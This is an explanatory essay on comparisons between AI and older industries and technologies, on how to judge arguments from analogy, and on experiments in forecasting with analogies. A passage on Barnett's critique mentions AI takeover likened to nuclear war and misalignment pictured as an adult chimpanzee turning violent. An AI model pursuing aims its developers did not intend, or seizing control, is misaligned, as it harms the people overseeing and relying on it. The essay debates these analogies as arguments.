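# Analogies Between AI and Other Industries: What They Can and Cannot Show

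## What comparisons between AI and other industries have been made?

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with older industries to make forecasts about it or propose ways to govern it. Investors look at railways and telecoms, economists look at electricity, and arms-control scholars look at nuclear weapons. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, compared AI with electricity in a talk at Stanford more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Lynch, 2017).

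The kind of analogy that matters in these debates is an argument that because two things are alike in some respects, what is true of one is probably true of the other in a further respect. The familiar case is called the source, and the case the conclusion is about is called the target. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example of comparing an electric circuit to a plumbing system, where the plumbing is the source and the circuit is the target. Someone who knows that a narrow pipe lets less water through can correctly guess that a thin wire lets less current through. But they might also wrongly guess that a cut wire spills electricity the way a cut pipe spills water, because they don't know that current needs an unbroken loop. A difference that bears on the conclusion, like this one, is called a disanalogy. Water is also wet and current is not, but that difference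 has no bearing on the guess about thickness.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, explains that the parts of two analogous things must relate to one another in the same way, though the parts themselves may look nothing alike. Even then, the conclusion is usually uncertain, and sometimes very uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives as a weak case Thomas Reid's 1785 suggestion that other planets may have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. Philosophers have developed tests to distinguish strong analogies from weak ones.

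Calling AI "the new electricity" is a metaphor, which need only point out a resemblance. It becomes an analogy when someone draws a conclusion from it, as Ng did when he said that AI would transform industries just as electricity had. In practice the distinction is blurry. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 survey for the Institute for Law & AI, uses the two words more or less interchangeably, partly because people seem to process both in similar ways.

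These comparisons are mostly about the work of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models learn from very large amounts of data and need a great deal of compute, the hardware and processing used to train and run them. The same model can write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nobody has a long record of such systems to reason from, and people want answers quickly because the systems are spreading quickly. According to Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs* summary, about 30 percent of Americans were using AI less than four years after ChatGPT's release, five times the share that used smartphones, the internet or electricity at a comparable stage.

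Experts also disagree about what kind of technology AI is. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast their view with that of *AI 2027*, a scenario reflecting worry about imminent superintelligence. They report that the two camps disagree even about things observable today, such as how fast people are adopting AI. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, says the fundamental question is whether AI is "normal" in the way that electricity, the car and the internet were. Comparisons with older industries give this debate a familiar reference point.

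### The range of comparisons

Maas gives the number of analogies in his LawAI survey as 55, although his table has 56 rows. He sorts them into five groups:

- **What AI is.** The entries run from a field of science or ordinary software to a brain, an alien or a mere trick.
- **How it works.** Here AI is an agent, an evolutionary process, or a pattern-matcher that does no more than complete text.
- **How people relate to it.** They may treat it as a tool, an animal, a slave or a mirror held up to humanity.
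- **What people use it for.** This is the largest group, with 15 entries, among them a companion, a judge, a weapon, a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, and a general enabling technology like electricity.
- **What it causes.** AI appears as a pollutant, as a source of legal uncertainty, and as a revolution on the scale of the agricultural one.

Maas pairs each comparison with the issues it raises for policymakers, such as procurement and product safety if AI is seen as a product, or races between states and the spread of the technology if it is likened to nuclear weapons.

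Many of the entries are not strictly analogies. "Autonomous system" and "labor substitute" describe AI without comparing it to anything. Few entries name an industry with a history of its own. Electricity (which shares a row with fire and the internal combustion engine) and nuclear weapons do, but railways, aviation, tobacco and banking have no row. Later research has not filled the gap in financial comparisons. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of studies mainly from 2025, covers plenty of work on parrot, mirror and assistant metaphors, but notes that the phrase "AI bubble" has had no sustained analysis as a metaphor.

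Comparing AI to other industries has one large advantage over comparing it to brains, aliens or animals, because industries leave records. Anyone can look up the share prices and bankruptcies of railway companies, or the results of past regulations, and check whether the history supports the comparison. Nobody can do that for a first contact with aliens, and comparisons with brains are mostly about how AI works inside, which helps little with questions about investment or regulation. It therefore makes sense to focus on comparisons with industries and technologies.

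### Comparisons about AI's trajectory

Some of these analogies concern how fast AI will spread, how much it will add to output, and whether the people paying for it will get their money back. Electricity is the most common comparison, and people draw different forecasts from it. Ng concluded in 2017 that AI would transform almost every industry "in the next several years". Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity in their original essay and expect profound effects, but they think these will come slowly. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's site, gives the timescale as "Over decades."

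They describe four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn the models into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only move so fast, so a better model does little to speed up the last one. Ng's claim about breadth may well still hold, but his timing looks weaker. In August 2026 the bank JP Morgan still found that broad productivity gains in the US "remain elusive", as The Indian Express' *AI’s trillion-dollar bet* reports.

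Electricity supplies more than one analogy. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. Afterwards, output per hour stayed at its higher level, but the growth rate fell back. The dynamo and the microscope stand for technologies whose effect on growth lasts longer. AI also differs from electricity in that most people already had a computer or smartphone to use it on when it arrived, whereas electricity grids took decades to build, a contrast that Minval Politika also relays. This difference bears directly on how fast individuals can start using AI, but much less on how fast a hospital or a ministry can reorganise around it.

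People compare AI to railways and telecoms when they discuss its finances. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed is nervous about the parallels he sees with the American railroad boom of the 1870s, which ended in a bust and a financial crisis, according to WBUR's *Is the AI boom reminiscent of the 1870s railroad boom* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) summarises an estimate by the Columbia economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh that AI will take a larger share of US national output than the railways did.

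Onwurah (2026), in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, uses the telecoms bust of the early 2000s, which she lived through as an engineer, to argue that governments should plan for a crash. One company she worked for compared the boom to a gold rush, telling investors that it was best to be selling the shovels, meaning that whoever built the infrastructure would be safe. A telecoms equipment maker she worked for then went under.

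Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, draws a more optimistic lesson from the same bust. PPC Land's *Bezos compares AI investment surge to internet bubble at Italian Tech Week* quotes him as saying that the firms that laid the fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, "but the fiber optic cable was still there and we got to use ...". *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (Paoli, 2025) reports that he told the same audience that the biotech and pharmaceutical bubble of the 1990s had ruined investors but still produced life-saving drugs, and that he distinguished such "industrial" bubbles from financial ones, which he considers more harmful. Onwurah and Bezos largely agree about what happened, but she focuses on the losses to the firms and their workers, while he focuses on what was left for everyone else.

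A single past case can show that something is possible, but not how likely it is. Estimating likelihood requires a reference class, the set of past cases to which the new one belongs, and a base rate, the share of those cases that turned out a given way. Warren and Gildea (2026) provide both in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*. Gildea reviewed nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 booms that needed a physical buildout. About three quarters of those booms went bust, including American nuclear power in the 1970s and British bicycle making in the 1890s. Warren and Gildea add that in past busts, construction ran ahead of paying customers, which has not happened with AI so far.

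### Comparisons about how to govern AI

Other analogies are about governance, including which rules, agencies or treaties would work for AI and which have failed before. The most prominent comparison is with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the proposals it describes vary widely. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and colleagues suggested an international oversight body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the logic of mutual assured destruction, proposing that rival states would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could attack the infrastructure that the other's AI depends on. Cullen O'Keefe modelled "Chips for Peace" on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Participating states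 would regulate their own developers, share AI's benefits, and restrict essential inputs such as chips to states outside the arrangement.

Critics reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Hatz accepts this difference but thinks the comparison can still be useful, for instance as a warning about policies that will not transfer. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes outside audits, incident reporting and export controls for AI because catastrophic failures are possible in both fields. It also acknowledges that fission needs rare materials, whereas an AI model spreads easily once someone releases its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the rules would have to work much faster.

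Some governance analogies draw on several industries. A 2017 study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, which Hatz includes, examined how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology, with the goals of preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful uses and limiting catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on social media, whose effects on society nobody could have predicted from the technology. They conclude that policymakers should build resilience, the capacity to respond to unforeseen harms, rather than rely on prediction.

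The table sets out the main sources, with one or two users of each.

| Source | Bears on | Who has used it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Trajectory | Ng, via Lynch; Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology | AI will change nearly every industry; the change will be gradual |
| Railways | Trajectory | Ahamed, via WBUR | A building boom can end in a financial crisis |
| Telecoms | Trajectory | Onwurah; Bezos, via PPC Land | Governments should plan for a crash; useful infrastructure outlives its builders |
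| Nuclear weapons | Governance | Altman and Hendrycks, via Hatz | AI needs an international oversight body; mutual vulnerability could deter rivals |
| Drugs | Trajectory | Bezos, via Paoli | Society can gain where investors lose |
| Aviation | Trajectory | Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology | Institutions can keep old technology for decades, as air traffic control has |
| Nuclear power | Trajectory | Warren and Gildea | Most booms that need heavy building end in a bust |
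| Finance | Trajectory | Bezos, as a contrast, via Paoli | An AI bust would do less harm than a financial one |
| Social media | Governance | Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology | Social effects defy prediction, so policy should aim at resilience |
| Genetic engineering | Governance | Allen and Chan, on biotechnology, via Hatz | Past government handling of risky technologies can inform AI policy |

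Drugs, aviation and nuclear power appear in the table for what they suggest about money and adoption, but people also use them in arguments about governance. Drug and aircraft makers need pre-market approval, which means a regulator must accept evidence that a product is safe enough before it can be sold. Airlines and nuclear plants also study near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. These points are separate from financial ones, such as whether biotech shareholders lost money in the 1990s, so saying that AI is "like the drug industry" is vague unless the speaker specifies which similarity they mean.

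Tobacco and encryption also appear in arguments about governance. Tobacco companies publicly disputed the harm their product did, which makes them an obvious warning about self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that outsiders cannot read them, is closer to AI in one respect, because it can be sent as code, like a model's weights. In the 1990s, the US government found it hard to stop such code from crossing borders.

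## What makes an argument from analogy strong or weak?

Nearly all of these comparisons fit one pattern. The source S and the target T share some features A, and S has a further feature B, so T probably has B too. For example, someone might argue that an independent regulator would make AI safer because one made flying safer. Here S is aviation, T is AI, and B is becoming safer under an independent regulator. The shared features A might be that both technologies are complicated, are built by a handful of companies, and can kill people when they fail.

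An argument from analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for separating good analogical arguments from bad ones. Philosophers have had more success identifying what to look for when judging one. The number of similarities is a poor guide to an argument's strength.

### Why counting similarities fails

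Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because the total depends on how one divides up the properties. John Stuart Mill proposed roughly this method in 1843, reasoning that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 0.9 chance that they share the next one. But the fact that private companies build both aircraft and AI could count as one similarity, or an advocate of the analogy could count shareholders, competition and trade secrets as three. The total also depends on who is counting, since advocates usually list similarities and critics usually list differences.

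Even an honest count of similarities would miss what matters most, their relevance. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, a 1987 paper on how computers could reason from single cases, Davies and Russell describe two people, Bob and John, who own the same model of 1982 Ford Mustang. John's car is worth about $3,500, so Bob's probably is too. John's car is also red, but that is no reason to think Bob's is. Both arguments start from the same similarities, so the amount of similarity can't explain why only the first is any good.

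The structural match that defines an analogy for Gentner doesn't guarantee relevance either. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", among lines. Swans of the same colour tend to flock together, but nobody would conclude from this that lines of the same length do.

Sometimes a closer match weakens an argument from analogy. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

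### What has to connect the features

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Reading across shows what the two have in common, and reading down shows how the features within each one depend on each other. The known similarities are the positive analogy, the known differences are the negative analogy, and the features of the source that the target may or may not share are the neutral analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces these terms to John Maynard Keynes. In the aviation example, the positive analogy includes the fact that failures can kill, and the negative analogy includes the fact that copying an AI model costs almost nothing while every aircraft has to be built. Whether a regulator would make AI safer is in the neutral analogy, as the conclusion of any argument from analogy must be at the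 start.

Hesse's main requirement was that the shared feature be causally linked to the inferred feature in the source, with no strong reason to deny that the same kind of link could exist in the target. She also ruled out analogies where the target is known to lack something causally central to the source. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. In her view, that comparison became unacceptable once they learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

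Her causal demand is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. He listed twelve properties that lightning and the fluid shared, including their colour, their crooked path and their ability to melt metal, but he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points. His guess was still reasonable, but he could test it with a rod. A government that wants to know whether a regulator would make AI safer has to set one up and wait some years, so it has much more reason to ask for a causal link first.

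In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha replaced Hesse's conditions with two looser ones. The first, "prior association", requires a clear connection between A and B in the source, which can be a cause but also a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. The second, "potential for generalization", requires reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical disanalogy to prevent it. In practice, one spells out the connection in the source, lists what it depends on, and checks whether the target is known to lack any of those things. Bartha illustrates this with geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge that guess, a mathematician checks whether the steps of the proof for rectangles have counterparts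 in three dimensions, regardless of how much a box looks like a rectangle.

The same procedure works on the regulator. Suppose flying became safer because investigators could trace a crash to a faulty part, and the regulator could then order airlines to replace that part in every aircraft of the same type. Those aircraft would go on flying for decades. The argument then depends on faults being traceable and on products staying in use long enough for a fix to matter. AI may well lack both, since developers replace their models within months and often can't explain why a model did what it did. Now suppose instead that flying became safer because the regulator stopped airlines from saving money on maintenance. How often the product changes would then matter much less. The same difference between the two industries can defeat one version of the argument but not the other, so it makes little sense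 to ask whether AI is "really" like aviation.

If an argument passes Bartha's tests, its conclusion deserves to be taken seriously, but passing them doesn't show that the conclusion is probable, and Bartha doesn't claim that it does.

John Norton goes further and denies that any general principle licenses these arguments. He thinks each one rests on a particular fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. He concluded that the moon has mountains, because mountain tops on Earth also catch the sun first. His argument rests on the fact that light and shadow work the same way in both places, so it doesn't matter how Earth-like the moon is otherwise.

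In the argument for an AI regulator, the covering fact might be that companies spend too little on safety when other people bear the cost of accidents. If that is true of AI developers, it supports having a regulator directly, and aviation becomes one piece of evidence for the general fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Norton's account gives little guidance unless the covering fact is already plain. This objection is fair and applies to most arguments about AI, because both sides accept that airlines and AI labs are companies with accidents to worry about but disagree about whether oversight would change their behaviour in the same way.

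Davies and Russell wanted a condition that would make the conclusion certain. They saw two problems. The background knowledge must be enough to justify the inference, but it mustn't be so much that the source becomes redundant. Someone who already has a formula for the price of a 1982 Mustang has no need to ask what John's is worth. Their solution is to know that A settles whether something has B, without knowing which way it settles it. They call this "determination", and in its simplest form it looks like this:

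(for every x, if A(x) then B(x)) or (for every x, if A(x) then not B(x))

Suppose the source and target share property A, and either everything with A has property B or nothing with A does. Then checking whether the source has B shows whether the target does. The idea extends to quantities. If two cars agree in make, model, design, engine, condition and year, they agree in value. Those features don't determine colour, which is why the argument about red paint fails. Nationality also determines native language, with a few exceptions, so hearing one Brazilian talk lets you guess what language another will speak. For connections that hold only most of the time, *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) offers a statistical counterpart called "uniformity".

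People who argue from analogy rarely know the determination rule they need. Researchers test drugs on animals because they don't know all the factors that matter. Likewise, whether a regulator works may depend on its budget, its legal powers, the product and the political climate, and nobody has a complete list. Looking for the rule is still useful because it can expose the weak point in an argument. An advocate who can't name the factors that determined the outcome in aviation can't know whether AI matches aviation on them.

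### Five kinds of claim

The evidence an analogy needs also depends on how strong a conclusion someone draws from it. The philosopher Susan Stebbing was fairly kind to Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets because he concluded only that such life was "not unreasonable" to suppose. He would have needed far more evidence to assign it a probability.

A comparison between AI and another industry can support five kinds of claim. The weakest is vocabulary, where the comparison only supplies a word or a category. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of explaining "dual-use", a term for technology with both peaceful and harmful applications, to someone who has never heard it. One could use gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a germ new abilities to study it. The example only has to be clear. But the listener may come away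 picturing AI as a deadly germ, which nothing in the example supports.

An existence proof needs only one well-documented case. The same post offers cigarettes as an example for an optimist who doubts that any technology could do more harm than good. Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before*, a study of how Americans governed earlier technologies, describes a more surprising case. In 1976, after biologists had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a board that met in public twice a week to debate the dangers. The city then passed rules stricter than the federal ones, and soon afterwards became a centre of the biotechnology industry. So strict local rules don't always drive an industry away, though this one case can't show how often they do.

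A claim about a mechanism, meaning how one thing led to another, needs evidence for each step. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing their results on nuclear fission. As Aidinoff and Kaiser recount, Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the leading American journal, took this as confirmation of their suspicions, and pressed their government harder. Anyone who wants to apply this to AI labs that stop publishing has to show that rivals read the labs' papers, would notice the gap, and would draw the same conclusion from it. Even then, the effect might be too small to matter compared with what rivals can learn from products and departing staff.

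Estimating how likely something is requires a base rate. This in turn requires a reference class defined without looking at the outcomes, a count of the failures as well as the successes, and a reason for putting AI in that class. Gildea tries to establish a base rate in a review of past building booms.

The claim that needs the most support is that copying an institution, such as an agency or treaty, will do for AI what the original did elsewhere. Supporting it requires a known mechanism, a record of how often similar institutions have worked, and evidence that AI policymakers have or can get the conditions the original relied on, such as legal powers, expert staff and cooperative companies. It also requires knowing which part of the institution produced the result. People often cite the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists drafted safety rules for gene splicing, as proof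 that scientists can govern their own research. Aidinoff and Kaiser reply that the meeting was a small part of a much larger process, in which cities like Cambridge debated the scientists' recommendations and in some cases tightened them. An AI conference modelled on Asilomar alone would leave out the part that, on their account, won the public's trust. They advise policymakers to use several historical cases together and to consider how each differs from AI.

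This ranking is rough, because an insurer can have an excellent base rate for house fires and still know little about the mechanism behind most of them. In her review of the nuclear comparison, Hatz instead sorts analogies by the function they serve in research.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher lists 20 hazardous industries that gained an independent regulator and finds that 15 became safer afterwards. (The counts in this example are invented.) What is the chance that AI would become safer too?

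A standard way to estimate it is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s successes in n cases, the chance that the next case is a success is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases, and that the new case is drawn from the same pool as the old ones. The extra 1 and 2 keep small samples from producing extreme estimates. After one success in one case, the rule gives 2/3 instead of 1. For the 20 industries, it gives 16/22, or 0.73.

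But AI products change quickly. Suppose that only 4 of the 20 industries had products that changed every year, and that 2 of those 4 became safer. The rule now gives 3/6, or 0.50. The table adds two more selections from the same 20 industries, along with the range that has a 90 percent chance of containing the true rate if the rule's assumptions hold.

| Cases used (invented) | Became safer | Laplace estimate | 90% interval |
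|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 industries | 15 of 20 | 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.87 |
| Those whose products changed yearly | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| Five that an advocate of regulation picked | 5 of 5 | 0.86 | 0.61 to 0.99 |
| Five that an opponent picked | 0 of 5 | 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.39 |

The gap between 0.73 and 0.50 illustrates the reference class problem. AI belongs to the class of hazardous industries, to the class of hazardous industries with fast-changing products, and to many others, such as industries with only a few large firms. Each class can have its own success rate, and arithmetic alone can't determine which to use. A narrow class usually resembles the new case more closely, but it contains fewer examples. With four cases, the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.81, so regulators in such industries might succeed anywhere from about one time in five to about four times in five.

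The lower figure is very weak evidence that regulators struggle with fast-changing products. Four industries drawn at random from the 20 would include no more than two successes about a quarter of the time. Someone with no other reason to think that the pace of change matters should therefore stay close to 0.73, though good evidence that regulators work by ordering fixes to long-lived products would be a reason to move towards 0.50, or below it. So choosing the class means answering Bartha's question about what the connection in the source depends on.

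The last two rows of the table are more worrying. The advocate and the opponent each describe five of the example's cases truthfully, yet their intervals don't overlap. The bias entered when they chose their cases, before any calculation, so no formula can correct for it, and the only remedy is to see the cases they left out.

All 20 cases together still wouldn't show that the regulators made the industries safer. Industries tend to get a regulator after a terrible year, and a better year often follows a terrible one whatever anybody does. If three quarters of the hazardous industries without a regulator also became safer over the same period, the regulators would have made no visible difference. The cases may not be independent either. If ten of the regulators copied their rules from the same agency, the researcher has learned less than 20 independent cases would have shown.

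### The case against most AI risk analogies

Barnett (2024) argues in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* that most of these comparisons should be dropped because they make people feel they have a specific and credible model of how AI will behave, when no such model exists. The ten examples Barnett collected from well-known writers and researchers include Geoffrey Hinton likening an AI takeover to nuclear war, Joe Carlsmith likening AI to an engineered virus, and Ezra Klein describing coders summoning something through a portal.

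Barnett also thinks people choose analogies for the picture they evoke. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but "could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asks why the comparison is to a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows that misalignment, meaning an AI with aims its developers didn't intend, is logically possible, but he denies that it makes misalignment plausible. In the terms used here, he accepts the analogy as an existence proof but not as evidence for anything like a base rate.

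Barnett doesn't object to analogies that explain a concept or illustrate what a speaker means. He also accepts them as members of a reference class, if they come from a search for all the relevant examples, not just those that suit the arguer's view. Otherwise, he wants direct arguments about AI.

In the comments, David Manheim replied that the AI systems at issue don't exist yet, so there is little to argue from directly. Barnett had called his own expectations a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, but Manheim answered that this also rests on intuition and hides the reasoning, whereas an analogy at least makes the argument visible. RobertM said that analogies help people quickly find where they disagree. Chris Leong argued that most people need something concrete. He suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining which is better, and noted that the interview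 with Cotra had done this by mentioning the view that AI is a tool like Google Maps. Barnett answered that most intelligent AI optimists don't see AI that way. If he is right, pairing helps only when the rival is one the other side would choose.

Barnett has the stronger case on the point that matters most to him. Most of the replies defend analogies as a way to communicate, which he had already conceded. Manheim makes a stronger objection, that nobody has a neutral method for predicting systems that don't exist. This is true, but it makes everyone's forecast less reliable and doesn't show that a chimpanzee is better evidence than a dog. Each side could find reasons for its animal. People bred dogs for temperament, much as developers train models to behave well, but humans have never managed to domesticate most species. This is the reference class problem again, and there is very little data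 to settle it.

Barnett's criticism applies less to comparisons with industries, because industries have records to check. But the people making these comparisons also choose their cases, so the records help only if someone looks up the cases they left out. Testing whether analogies improve forecasts in practice is a separate task that requires experiments.

### Questions to ask of a comparison

1. What exactly is the conclusion, and is it a claim about vocabulary, an existence proof, a mechanism, a base rate or an institutional template?
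2. What produced the result in the source, and how good is the evidence for that?
3. Does AI have the features that this depended on? If nobody knows, what would settle it?
4. Who chose the cases, and what happened in the ones they left out?
5. How many cases remain after removing those that differ from AI in a way that affects the conclusion?
6. Would the result have come about anyway, without the rule or institution that gets the credit?
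7. Is there direct evidence about AI that makes the comparison unnecessary?

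## Do analogies improve forecasts and decisions?

Experiments suggest that analogies can make forecasts more accurate, but the evidence is limited and the gains depend on how people use the analogies. Green and Armstrong ran the main test in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). They suspected that people usually look for a past case that supports the forecast they already favour, and stop once they find one. Their "structured analogies" method separates the search for cases from the forecast.

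An expert reads a description of a situation and lists as many similar past cases as possible. The expert then notes how each case resembles and differs from the situation, scores its similarity from 0 to 10, and says which possible outcome it points to. An administrator uses the outcome from the highest-scoring case as the forecast.

### Tests of structured analogies

Green and Armstrong's 2004 working paper, which has the same title, describes the test in detail. They emailed experts short accounts of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a threatened strike by professional athletes, and a standoff between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and threw out the answers of anyone who recognised one. For each conflict, the experts were given three to six possible outcomes to choose from. The table gives the share of correct forecasts, averaged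 across the eight conflicts.

| Method | Correct | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% | n/a |
| Unaided expert judgement | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% | 97 |
| Structured analogies, one case listed | 38% | 53 |
| Structured analogies, two or more cases listed | 56% | 44 |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Unaided experts were only slightly more accurate than guessing. Experts using structured analogies did better than unaided experts on all of the eight conflicts except a nurses' pay dispute. A single analogy added little, since experts who tried the method but couldn't think of any cases were still right 34 percent of the time.

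The experts were also worse than the administrator's rule at using their own cases. In 22 instances, an expert's forecast contradicted the outcomes of the cases that expert had listed. Those forecasts were right 25 percent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 percent.

Experts' confidence was not a reliable guide to their accuracy either. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a related study by the same researchers, in which experts' forecasts of conflicts were right 28 percent of the time when their confidence was high and 41 percent of the time when it was low.

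The 60 percent figure needs the most caution. It comes from 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict, so a few lucky answers could have raised it a lot. People who can name two similar disputes, including one they lived through, may also understand disputes better to begin with. General experience doesn't seem to explain the result, because experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. But Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to methods at random, so they can't rule out other differences between the groups.

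They also counted the 44 forecasts from experts who could think of no analogies as unaided judgement. Counting those forecasts under the analogy method, which the experts had tried to use, narrows its lead over unaided judgement from 14 percentage points to roughly 12. That is still a useful gain, though eight conflicts are a small sample.

It is unclear why knowing several cases helped. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling all the cases, but accuracy was only 39 or 40 percent, which suggests that pooling was not the reason. Perhaps someone who thinks of several cases is more likely to find a close match.

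Two earlier studies had mixed results. In one, 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic and twice as likely to finish on time. In the other, a procedure that used past sales promotions to forecast new ones did no better than an expert buyer.

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami later tried a simpler version on business students. The students read about a disguised European space mission and estimated what share of its scientific objectives it would achieve, choosing from five ranges. Unaided, 22.6 percent of students picked the right range, and with analogies, 27.3 percent did. When students discussed their analogies in small groups, 57.1 percent of the groups picked the right range.

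These percentages make the results look stronger than they are. The first two match 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the number of correct answers didn't rise. The third matches four groups out of seven. The students had also seen the mission in earlier rounds, and the groups had two hours for the exercise, compared with five minutes for unaided judgement. In Green and Armstrong's test, by contrast, experts who consulted colleagues did no better than those who worked alone.

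Litsiou and colleagues also cite a 2018 review in which structured analogies reduced forecasting errors by an average of 40 percent across ten comparisons from three studies. Armstrong and Green, who invented the method, also wrote that review. The method looks promising, but it needs larger, independent tests.

### Irrelevant resemblances

An analogy can also make a judgement worse. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when a player's description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

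Gilovich then gave 42 political science students an imaginary international crisis and asked what should be done. The versions differed in details that hinted at different wars. In one, refugees fled in boxcars, which recalled the Second World War, and in another they fled in small boats, which recalled Vietnam. How refugees travel has no bearing on whether to send troops, but the hints changed what the students recommended. These were small studies and the students had nothing at stake, but the results show that an irrelevant resemblance can affect people's judgement, including that of people who know the field well.

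*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) reviews research that helps explain this. Surface features strongly affect which past case comes to mind, but once people are considering a case, they are much better at comparing causes and ignoring superficial differences. So the greatest danger may come before careful reasoning starts, when people think of one case and overlook a better one.

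Careful comparison also has limits, because people can match the same two situations consistently but differently. Just after the 1991 Gulf War began, Spellman and Holyoak asked students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler, and to match the other leaders and countries to those of the Second World War. Of the 42 students who gave usable answers, 21 matched President Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with the United States of the Second World War, while 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. The other eight mixed the two pairings.

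Both of the common answers are coherent, but they suggest different courses of action. Britain went to war when Germany invaded Poland, whereas the United States waited until Japan attacked it. An analogy can therefore be coherent and still leave open what should happen next.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting starts from the record of a whole group of similar cases, including the failures. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo illustrated the idea in 1993 with a story that Green and Armstrong retell. Kahneman was on a team designing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members predicted they would need 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague with long experience of such projects how similar teams had fared. The colleague said about 40 percent had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was weaker than average,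 and it eventually took eight years to finish.

Kahneman and Lovallo called the first kind of estimate the "inside view", because it came from the details of the team's own plan, and the second the "outside view". The colleague already knew about the other teams when he made his own prediction, but hadn't thought to use them.

One vivid success, such as a famous curriculum that took two years, would have made the team's forecast worse. Structured analogies only partly guard against this, because the forecast still comes from the one case the expert scores as most similar. A reference class draws on all the cases, but the forecaster still has to choose the class and needs a record of its members' outcomes. Kahneman's colleague was working from memory and may have forgotten some of the quicker teams.

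Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the idea into a procedure for transport planning. Planners collect the cost overruns of similar finished projects, then raise the new project's budget by enough to have covered most of them. In 2004, consultants used it on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected the line to cost £320 million. The consultants estimated that a budget of £400 million would have an 80 percent chance of being enough.

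The trams that opened in 2014 combined parts of that line with parts of another, and they cost well over £700 million. Because the route changed, this is a poor test of either figure, but the method at least moved the estimate in the right direction.

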